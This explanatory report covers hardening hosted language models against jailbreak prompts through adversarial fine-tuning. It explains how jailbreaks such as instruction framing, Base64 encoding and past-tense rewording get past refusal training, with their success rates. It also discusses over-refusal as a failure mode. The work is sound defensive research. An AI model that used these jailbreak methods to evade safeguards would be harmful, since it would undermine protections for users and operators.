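# Hardening language models against jailbreak prompts through hosted fine-tuning

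## Jailbreak prompts, hosted fine-tuning and adversarial training

A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a language model give help its developers trained it to refuse. Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which an AI provider trains a copy of its model on a customer's examples and runs it for them, usually without releasing the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Providers sell the service for jobs such as classification, translation or producing a fixed output format, but a customer can also submit jailbreak prompts paired with refusals as training examples. Researchers call this adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks paired with the answers it should have given.

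Researchers have studied fine-tuning as a defense against jailbreak prompts mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Customers of a hosted service work under tighter limits. The few experiments that tested this defense through a hosted service all used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why refusal training can fail on a reworded request

Developers first train a chat model to predict text from a very large corpus, then to follow instructions. They also train it to refuse certain kinds of request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attack in which the attacker takes a prompt P that the model refuses and submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The attacker works through the chat window and cannot see the weights or change the operator's standing instructions.

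Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreak prompts work. In one, which they called "competing objectives", a user can add instructions about how the reply must open or which words it must avoid. The model has been heavily trained to obey harmless instructions like these, and once a reply has opened agreeably, a refusal is unlikely to follow. To check that the instructions themselves mattered, the researchers inverted one set of them so that the prompt invited an apology instead of forbidding it. GPT-4 then gave no restricted answer to any prompt in their set.

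The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. The text corpus covers far more than the refusal examples do, so a model may be able to read a request in Base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits) without having been trained to refuse one in that form. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded against leading 2023 models on over 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues evaluated.

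A jailbreak can reword a request much more slightly than an encoding does. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past, up to 20 times. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. With past-tense versions, it complied with 57% on a single attempt and 88% when one unsafe reply in 20 attempts counted as compliance. Questions about the future worked less well, at 61%, which suggests that the model's refusals depended partly on how historical a question sounded.

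*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the model changes its answer because a request is presented differently, even though the intent is the same. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) cites experiments on open-weight models in which harmfulness and refusal had separate internal representations, and some attacks weakened the refusal signal while the representation of harmfulness remained. If this also holds for hosted models, a customer would only need to train the model to refuse harmful requests phrased in more ways, without teaching it what is harmful.

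### Customer, users and provider

Suppose a company runs a homework tutor on a model it rents from a provider. The company is the defender, and the attackers are some of its users. They control only what they type, but they can try as often as they like and revise a failed attempt after reading the reply. Researchers call an attack adaptive when someone designs or optimises it against the defended model itself.

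The provider controls the weights and did the original refusal training. It may also run filters, which are separate models or rules that check inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. The company writes the standing instructions, can add its own filter, and can send the provider training examples, but it cannot inspect the weights or rewrite the training procedure.

Providers work on making their models resistant to jailbreaks, but a tutoring company may want more resistance than they supply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans to train models to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) looking for ways through. However, the paper covers only harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and a tutoring company has to worry about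 many less severe ones.

Its list of unacceptable answers may also differ from the provider's. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test of 510 harmful behaviours, sorts them into categories partly because developers may want to prevent different things. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gives "policy-compliant outputs" as a reason for businesses to fine-tune, although Microsoft sells the service. OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories before the customer can deploy it, but its *Direct preference optimization* also tells customers to run their own evaluations for their use case. The provider cannot know in advance what each product, such as a children's tutor or a legal research tool, should refuse.

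### From a file of examples to a named model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how to fine-tune a model on the company's hosted service, which it is now winding down. The customer writes a text file with one example per line, each containing a user's message and the reply the model should have given. To harden a model against jailbreaks, some lines pair a jailbreak prompt with a refusal, and others pair an ordinary question with a helpful answer. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones.

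The customer uploads the file and receives an identifier for it, then creates a training job that specifies the file, the base model to copy and the training method. The job runs on the provider's machines for minutes or hours. When it finishes, the customer gets a model name that begins with "ft:" and includes the name of the base model, and OpenAI lets the customer add a suffix. The customer's software then sends requests to that name as it did to the base model. The weights never leave the provider. OpenAI also advises setting aside some of the examples before training, so that the customer can test the result on material the model has not seen.

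Three training methods matter for hardening. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt to favour the one marked as better. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely (OpenAI, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*).

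### The adversarial training objective

The mathematics comes from work on image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote defence and attack as one nested problem: find the weights that do best when an attacker does its worst. Later work carried the idea over to language models and added a term to keep the model useful. In one common notation the objective is

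$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{x'\in T(x)} L(\theta;\,x',\,y)\Big]\;+\;\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\in U}\big[L(\theta;\,u,\,v)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which training can change. D is a collection of harmful requests x, each with a safe answer y, normally a refusal. T(x) is the set of attacks the defender wants to withstand, meaning all the permitted ways of disguising x, and x′ is one of them. U is a collection of ordinary messages u with good answers v. 𝔼 means an average over the collection, and λ sets how much ordinary conversation counts.

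L is the loss, which grows as the desired answer becomes less probable. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. If the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6.

The inner "max" is the attack, which finds the disguise under which the model is least likely to refuse each harmful request. Training is the outer "min", which adjusts the weights to make refusal more likely under that disguise. As the weights change, a different disguise may become the worst one, so the search has to start again. This approach offers a strong guarantee. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small even for the worst permitted attack, then no permitted attack succeeds.

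Without the λ term, a model could satisfy the formula by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues found a term of this kind necessary to prevent that, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024).

With language, searching for the worst disguise takes a lot of computation. Even if attacks could only append a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to a request, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would allow about 10⁹⁰ such strings. Mazeika and colleagues approximated the search with a gradient method, which uses the model's weights to calculate which token substitutions are promising. Producing one attack from scratch took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, even for a small model. They therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step, they optimized eight of them further against the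 current weights and trained the model to refuse the updated versions. The run took 16 hours on a machine with eight such processors. Nobody can even write down the full set T(x) for disguises such as paraphrases, role play and changes of tense.

A customer who uploads a fixed file gives up the search altogether. The file holds n attacks a₁ to aₙ with refusals r₁ to rₙ, and m ordinary messages with their answers, and the provider's training approximately solves

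$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta;\,a_i,\,r_i)\;+\;\lambda\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta;\,u_j,\,v_j)$$

Static adversarial training replaces the "max" with an average over a fixed list of attacks. Because the list stays the same while the weights change, it may consist largely of attacks that stopped working early in the run. The guarantee is also lost, because the worst attack in T(x) is always at least as bad as the worst one on the list. A model can reach almost zero loss on every listed attack while some unlisted wording still draws out a harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues distinguish their own method from fine-tuning on pre-collected attacks because the latter does not adapt the model to worst-case attacks as training proceeds. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how far a list protects against attacks that are not on it, and training on one kind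 of attack may not protect against another.

The customer does keep some control over λ. If the service gives every example equal weight, λ equals m divided by n, so a file with 100 attacks and 900 ordinary conversations sets it to 9. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the same balance with a weight α on the attack loss and 1 − α on the ordinary loss. In the hosted case α is simply the adversarial share, the fraction of examples that are attacks paired with refusals, here 10%. (If long answers count for more than short ones in the provider's training, the true balance will lean further towards ordinary conversation, because refusals tend to be brief.)

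Research methods often make the specific harmful answer less likely as well as making the refusal more likely. A supervised file cannot do the former directly because it contains only wanted answers. Preference tuning comes closer, since each pair can mark a refusal as preferable to a harmful reply, and Xhonneux and colleagues note that its mathematical form is similar to that of the research methods.

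### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Two measurements recur in this field. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, within a stated number of attempts and according to a stated judge. The judge can be a person, another model, or a rule such as a search for refusal phrases. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process.

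Suppose the tutoring company picks 50 harmful requests, disguises each in ten ways, and sends all 500 prompts to its model. The judge marks 60 answers as harmful, spread across 30 of the requests. The ASR within ten attempts is 60%, although only 12% of the individual attempts succeeded. After fine-tuning, five attempts succeed, on four of the requests, so the ASR within ten attempts is 8%. The company also sends 200 harmless questions that sound risky. The original model refused six of them (3%), and the fine-tuned one refuses 40 (20%). The ASR and the refusal rate have to be read together, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

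An attack success rate is also nearly meaningless without the conditions under which it was measured. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are between different quantities, for instance when one study allows a single attempt and another counts the best of many. A company comparing its model before and after fine-tuning has to keep the requests, the number of attempts and the judge the same.

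The measured ASR can depend heavily on the judge. For the past-tense attacks against GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 88% with GPT-4 as judge and 65% with Llama-3 70B. The problem is worse at the low rates that a hardened model should show. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model. The ASR was 1.9% with one judge, 7.7% with another and 5.0% with a human annotator. The 7.7% came largely from refusals that the judge had flagged as successful attacks, mostly replies to requests about bombs or other weapons. A company relying on that judge could fine-tune its model to refuse properly and still have some refusals counted as successful attacks.

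Over-refusal figures also need care, because test designers choose safe prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (2023), a widely used set of such prompts, separates full refusals from partial ones; GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the prompts and partially refused another 2%. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) warns that such prompts do not represent what users normally ask. The tutor's 20% is therefore a refusal rate on hard cases. It could mean very few refusals of real homework questions, or many if the pupils are studying chemistry or the history of war.

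## What providers let customers train

All the direct experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI is closing in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's list of retirements, and their trained models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

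OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but it is shutting all three down. According to its guide to preference tuning, GPT-4.1 nano was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and the other two will follow on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned copy. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini will also shut down on 14 January. A company that finished hardening GPT-4.1 in early December 2026 could use the hardened model for less than six weeks, and a model trained on the last permitted day would run for eight days. OpenAI announced the January shutdown only three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

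Reinforcement fine-tuning seems to have ended at OpenAI already. OpenAI supported it only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers). OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the end date for o4-mini, its fine-tuned versions, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers can no longer repeat the direct experiments on the original model or try newer attacks on the models they produced.

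OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 mini to customers who lose a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-6 Luna to those who lose GPT-4.1. Its fine-tuning guides offer neither for training. OpenAI's *Changelog* records several GPT-6 releases between September and November 2026, with no fine-tuning for any of them. A customer who switches can keep its standing instructions, its filter and its test prompts, but it loses whatever the model learned from the training file. (Whether the newer model resists attacks better anyway is a matter for testing.)

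### Microsoft Foundry and other hosts

Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that hosts models from OpenAI and other developers, keeps some of the same models available for longer. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the three GPT-4.1 models, and preference tuning for all of these except GPT-4o mini. Reinforcement fine-tuning is available for o4-mini and GPT-5. Customers can also run supervised fine-tuning on four open-weight models, the largest of which is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

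Microsoft retires a fine-tuned model in two steps, first ending training and later ending use. Under the schedule it had published by June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and use the resulting models until 14 October 2027, which is nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown. The dates for GPT-4o and o4-mini are within about two weeks of these. Everyone else lost the right to train when the base models retired in October 2026.

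These dates can change. In February 2026 a Microsoft staff member posting as davevoutila (2026) promised, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, training on GPT-4o only until the end of September. The June schedule added about six months. A company may also need to check whether it counts as an existing customer. For deprecated models, this depends on whether the subscription has ever deployed that exact model version, so a new subscription opened by the same company does not inherit access. If the same rule applies to training, a company that used GPT-4.1 in one department might be unable to fine-tune it in another department with a separate subscription.

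The early retirement of base models also complicates measurement. A company on Foundry may still be able to train and run a hardened GPT-4.1 in 2027, but Microsoft will have stopped serving the original, so the company can compare the two only if it recorded the original's attack success rate beforehand. Otherwise, it could train a second copy on the ordinary conversations alone and use that as the baseline. This is arguably a better comparison, because it separates the effect of the attacks in the file from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

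GPT-5, first released in August 2025, is the newest OpenAI model that Foundry customers can train. Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 from private preview to general availability with restricted access in May. The base model retires from Foundry on 6 February 2027, and Microsoft's general rule is to allow training at least until then. Customers cannot train GPT-5 on a file of attacks paired with prewritten refusals, because reinforcement fine-tuning is the only method available and it requires a grader to score the model's own answers. Microsoft (2026) added the GPT-4.1 models as possible graders in April. It recommends the method for subjects such as mathematics and chemistry, where experts would agree on the right answer, but it is often less clear whether a reply to a disguised request is harmful.

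Microsoft also sells its own models, called MAI. The Decoder (2026) reported that developers can fine-tune the models' weights, and that a related service called Frontier Tuning uses reinforcement learning. Microsoft's most capable text model, MAI-Thinking-1, was in private preview when it was announced, according to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026). Microsoft said the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on a coding test. MAI-Thinking-1 would be more recent than any OpenAI model that customers can train, but nobody has published a test of jailbreak hardening on it.

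In 2025, Google's Vertex AI also offered supervised tuning of the Gemini 2.5 models, and Amazon Bedrock offered fine-tuning of Amazon's Nova models and of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Both services trained on uploaded examples and kept the trained weights on their own servers. Their lists of models may have changed since. Together and Fireworks, which host open-weight models, also trained on uploaded files in 2025 and let customers download the trained weights.

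The table sets out the OpenAI and Microsoft options as they stand in December 2026, going by the published schedules.

| Service | Models | Methods | Who can start training | Access to gradients and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | No |
| Foundry, older OpenAI models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | Supervised and preference; reinforcement on o4-mini only | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | No |
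| Foundry, GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers with restricted access | No |
| Foundry, open-weight models on Microsoft's machines | Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b | Supervised | Any customer (public preview) | No |
| Foundry, managed compute | Many models, none from OpenAI | Depends on the customer's own code | Customers with enough machine quota | Yes |

A company that has never fine-tuned a model therefore has little choice among OpenAI's models. It can seek access to GPT-5 through Microsoft and write a grader, or it can use an open-weight model. Customers cannot train any current OpenAI flagship on either service.

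### What a customer can adjust

Even where training is open to customers, they control only the contents of the training file and a few settings. For supervised fine-tuning, Foundry and OpenAI offer the same three: the number of epochs (complete passes through the file), the batch size (how many examples the model sees before each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which sets how large each update is.

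Batch size matters for hardening because it affects how many updates include an attack. Microsoft's default is 0.2% of the examples in the file, or two examples per update for a file with 100 attacks and 900 ordinary conversations. If the service shuffles the file, about 81% of updates will contain no attack, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The model would swing between learning to refuse and learning to help. With a batch of 20, only about 12% of updates would lack an attack. The customer can raise the batch size up to a limit that depends on the model, but no setting guarantees a fixed mixture of attacks and ordinary conversations in every batch.

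Foundry also restricts how the weights can change. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large matrix of weights as it was and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 needs 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Training therefore takes less compute, and Microsoft reports no significant loss of performance. Microsoft does not list the rank among its settings, so a customer who suspects that the correction is too small to hold enough new refusal behaviour cannot enlarge it.

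Foundry lets customers give each of the model's messages in a multi-turn conversation a weight of 0 or 1, and messages with weight 0 do not count towards the loss. A company can therefore include a long conversation in which an attacker builds up slowly to a harmful request, and train the model only on the refusal at the end. OpenAI's preference tuning handles only one-turn conversations, so it is a poor fit for attacks that unfold over many messages. Its beta setting, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the new model sticks to its earlier behaviour, and a high value is the cautious choice for a company worried about losing general ability.

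Both companies save a checkpoint, a usable copy of the model, at the end of each epoch and keep the last three. OpenAI recommends them for cases where a model improves early and then begins to memorise the training data. A company hardening a model could test each checkpoint on attacks it had kept out of that data. Foundry customers can also pause a job on an OpenAI model and try the partly trained version. Both services accept a fine-tuned model as the starting point for another job, so a customer can train it further on attacks that got through.

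Microsoft advises customers to run a fine-tuned chat model with the same system message (the standing instructions) they used in training, because it may otherwise perform worse than expected. This makes a defence harder to maintain, since companies often edit their system messages and each edit takes the model a little further from the conditions under which it learned to refuse. A company should at least repeat its attack tests after each change.

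Repeated training runs may differ too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 checkpoints, fine-tuned from two base models on two datasets, to test whether safety scores stay stable after minor changes, such as a different random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. Foundry lets customers fix the seed, and the same seed and settings should nearly always produce the same model. However, a company would learn more by training with several seeds and measuring how much the attack success rate varies.

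### Defences that need more than a file

Customers cannot run several of the stronger defences in the research literature through a file-upload service, because these defences need gradients or activations, which the service computes during training but does not show to customers. Gradients give the direction in which to change each of the model's weights to raise or lower the loss. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads a text.

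Mazeika and colleagues used gradients to keep updating their pool of attacks as the model changed. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search over words by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token. Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model. Write h(x) for the activations at some middle layer when the model reads a harmful request x. The defender solves

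$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta;\,h(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

where y is again the refusal and δ is a disturbance that the attacker adds to the activations, no larger than ε. At each step, the training code runs the request through the model up to the chosen layer and uses gradients to find the δ that makes refusal least likely. It then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. The defender does not have to think of any particular disguise. The hope is that many disguises, including ones nobody has tried, disturb the activations in similar ways. That hope needs testing, since a disturbance of activations may match no text that a user could type.

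Circuit breakers, another defence of this family, do not train the model to refuse at all. They target the activations that accompany harmful output. The defender keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations, h₀, with those of the model in training, h. For harmful texts z and ordinary texts u, the loss is roughly

$$c_1\,\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_0(z),\,h(z))\big)\;+\;c_2\,\big\|h_0(u)-h(u)\big\|$$

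The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and the second holds its activations on ordinary text in place. c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the two terms. If the training works, a jailbreak that gets past refusal still fails, because the model's output breaks down once it starts to produce harmful material.

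Neither objective can go into a training file, because the file has no place for δ or for an instruction about where the activations should point. A customer can run a gradient search on an open-weight model and copy the resulting attacks into the training file, but those attacks exploit the open-weight model's weaknesses.

Customers who want these defences need a model whose weights they can access. Microsoft's Foundry offers this through managed compute, where customers supply the virtual machines for training and hosting and have far more control over training. Microsoft says many customers lack the required machine quota, and OpenAI's models are not available this way. A company can do the same on any rented machine with enough memory, but it then has to give up the hosted model it wanted to protect and use a different one.

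Thinking Machines' Tinker, which launched in October 2025, lets customers write their own training loop. They send batches of text to the company's machines, which compute the gradients and update a LoRA adapter for an open-weight model. Customers can also supply their own loss if it depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. They can therefore generate new attacks between updates, fix the share of attacks in every batch, or lower the probability of a specific harmful reply. They cannot use circuit breakers or latent adversarial training, because both require access to the model's activations, which stay on the server.

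### Screening of training data and finished models

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident. A Stanford HAI policy brief (2024) reported some loss of safety even after training on harmless, commonly used datasets. Providers therefore check customers' training data and the resulting models. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes three checks they can use: filtering the training data, testing the finished model, and moderating its inputs and outputs in use.

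A provider's data filter can block a defender's training file because the file is full of harmful requests. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the company's most advanced tunable model, describes a scan of training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have Microsoft's permission to run a looser content filter on their own product.

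Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI documents whether its scan checks the prompts, the replies or the whole conversation. This could determine whether a hardening dataset is accepted. A filter that scored each message separately might reject a request for help with self-harm even though the next line was a refusal. A filter that checked only the replies would find only refusals and ordinary answers. Microsoft refers only to "your data", which could mean either. The severity threshold may help, since a short request usually contains less harmful detail than an answer would. The subject could also matter, because Microsoft's four categories do not obviously cover computer crime. A file of disguised hacking requests might therefore pass where one about violence failed.

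The best evidence that such files can pass is that OpenAI accepted researchers' attacks and refusals as training data for the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would accept the same files for GPT-4.1, and customers describe its current filter as hard to predict. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected training files for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini as unsafe. The customer said the files complied with OpenAI's policies and could get no explanation of what had triggered the block. Another complained that OpenAI had blocked a dataset a month after they prepared it. People whose files pass rarely post about it, so these complaints don't show how often the filter is wrong. Given these reports, it seems sensible to submit a small trial file before building a large one. On Foundry, a trial is free if the scan rejects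 the file, and the error message identifies the category that triggered the rejection.

The check on the finished model should be easier to pass, because training a model to refuse more should lower its failure rate in every category tested. Microsoft simulates conversations with the fine-tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model and does not pay for the training. OpenAI tests 13 categories, including illicit advice and instructions for self-harm, each with its own pass threshold. It tells the customer which categories the model failed, so the customer can add examples and retrain.

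Failures can still happen for reasons outside the customer's control. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses found that a dataset that had once passed OpenAI's check now failed with the same seed and settings. This points to a change at OpenAI's end, and a reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop it happening again. The failure was not necessarily a false alarm, because even harmless training data can loosen a model's refusals. A company that depends on regular retraining has to allow for such delays.

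Passing either company's check is weak evidence that hardening has worked. The categories concern harmful output, and neither company states that its check includes jailbreak prompts written to defeat the particular model. The published criteria also do not penalise over-refusal.

Moderation continues after deployment. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system for GPT-5 and later models that classifies requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly exceeds the threshold receives an error and a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. Customers can attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can block one attacker without blocking the whole company. OpenAI currently enforces this mainly against suspicious requests about biology and chemistry. The system does not affect a company hardening GPT-4.1, but a company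 that moves to a newer model and keeps testing it with hundreds of attack prompts could trigger the same warnings as a real attacker.

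## Building the training set

Besides attacks and ordinary conversations, a training file for hardening a model needs harmless prompts that look like attacks, paired with helpful answers.

Each line of an OpenAI training file is a record in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The record contains a list of messages, each labelled with its author. The table shows one record of each kind for the homework tutor, with placeholders in italics.

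| Part of the file | Standing instructions | User's message | Reply the model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | *the tutor's usual instructions* | *a role-play story* around *a harmful request* | *a refusal or a safe partial answer* |
| Harmless lookalike | *the tutor's usual instructions* | *a role-play story* around *a question about a siege in the history syllabus* | *a full answer* |
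| Ordinary conversation | *the tutor's usual instructions* | *a question about adding fractions* | *a worked solution* |

Nothing in a record marks it as an attack, so the company should keep its own list of where each prompt came from, which harmful request it contains and what kind of disguise it uses. It will need this list to remove duplicates and set aside test material.

### Sources of attack prompts

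Public collections are the quickest source of attacks. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on 3,725 attacks from HarmBench, which cover a broad range of harms. However, a company that trains on HarmBench can no longer use it as a test.

WildJailbreak is much larger, with about 262,000 prompts and answers, and its creators intended it for training. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how they made it. They took conversations that a moderation filter had flagged in two public chatbot logs, and kept 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set and found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which fell into some 5,700 groups. To produce the training attacks, language models rewrote plain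 harmful requests using two to seven random tactics. Filters removed rewrites that strayed off topic or were no longer harmful.

The resulting dataset covers many combinations of the tactics ordinary users try. It leaves out attacks that unfold over several messages, because the researchers collected only single-turn conversations, and it has none of the gibberish strings that gradient searches produce. It also dates from 2024, and its 13 risk categories may not match a particular company's list of unacceptable answers.

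WildJailbreak includes plain harmful requests as well as disguised ones, and a training file probably needs both. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model, on different parts of the collection. When they left out the disguised prompts, 57.5% of disguised test attacks succeeded. When they left out the plain ones, 20.8% of HarmBench's plain requests succeeded. With everything included, the success rates were 1.7% for disguised attacks and 3.1% for plain requests. This is indirect evidence for hosted services, since the researchers started from a base model with no refusal training. A hosted chat model already refuses most plain requests and may need fewer of them.

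A company can also have a model write the attacks, starting from the company's own list of forbidden requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, about eight for each, to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their set has many examples of this one disguise but none of any other.

But automatic attack generators tend to produce repetitive attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured how often different methods could find one, two and up to five distinct successful attacks on the same request within 30 attempts. Averaged over those five targets, combining tactics from chat logs scored 88% against Vicuna-7B, another open-weight model. PAIR, in which a model proposes an attack and revises it after seeing the reply, scored 60%. AutoDAN, which repeatedly alters jailbreaks written by people, scored 19%, roughly what a method would score if it nearly always found one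 attack but never a second. A company that filled its training file with AutoDAN's output would therefore get little variety.

The company's logs record what its users actually try under its own standing instructions. OpenAI recommends logged data for fine-tuning in general, but attacks can be rare in logs. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) searched about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. They had an open-weight model answer each prompt, ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation filter, and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers it flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, or one in about 365 prompts. At that rate, a company would have to search roughly 180,000 prompts to collect 500 attacks. The search would also miss any attack that failed against the model used to answer the prompts. Logs may therefore be more useful for deciding which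 disguises to generate than for supplying large numbers of examples. The company would also have to remove its users' personal details before uploading any logged data.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

Jailbreak collections contain a lot of mislabelled material. Piet and colleagues checked JailbreakHub, a set of prompts gathered from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts labelled as jailbreaks, but could confirm only about 900 as the kind they wanted, reusable jailbreaks that work with any harmful request. They threw out many stories written to obtain one particular thing, though a defender might want to keep these. They also found harmless prompts and notes on how to use a jailbreak.

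A harmless prompt labelled as an attack goes into the file with a refusal and teaches the model to over-refuse. An attack left among the ordinary conversations teaches the model to comply with attacks if its logged reply was helpful. The 54 jailbreaks in WildChat are a small share of the 19,700 prompts, but if a company added those conversations to a file with 500 attacks, the file could have one example of complying with an attack for every nine examples of refusing.

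The answers need checking too. The WildJailbreak researchers found that a general training set they planned to use contained replies that refused and then complied, so they removed every reply that contained refusal phrases. They also tried older public safety datasets as a source of training answers. The resulting model had an ASR of 66.0% on HarmBench's plain requests, worse than the 59.1% they got with no safety data. They suspected this was because the datasets were made for preference tuning, where the preferred answer only has to be better than its rival. Copying such answers into a supervised file can train the model on bad ones.

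Duplicates distort the training objective, because each copy of an attack counts again in the average. Piet and colleagues built part of their benchmark by drawing 3,000 jailbreaks from a website where users voted for their favourites. The 3,000 prompts use only 76 different disguises, combined with different harmful requests. The researchers repeated the disguises on purpose, to imitate how popular jailbreaks spread, but a company that used the set for training would be training its model on only a few popular disguises. A check for identical text would miss this repetition because the harmful requests differ, so it is better to compare the disguises alone. The WildJailbreak researchers grouped tactics by meaning, using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts) and a similarity threshold of 0.75.

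### Harmless lookalikes and ordinary conversations

WildJailbreak includes two kinds of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. About 50,000 are plain questions that contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, and about 79,000 are harmless questions rewritten with the same tactics as the attacks.

Without disguised harmless prompts, every role-play in the training file would end in a refusal, and the model could lower its loss by learning to refuse role-play. That would be a serious fault in a history tutor whose pupils use role-play to interview figures such as Napoleon. In the WildJailbreak experiments, models trained without disguised harmless prompts refused far more prompts of that kind. A simple way to write these examples is to put a harmless question inside each disguise used in the attacks.

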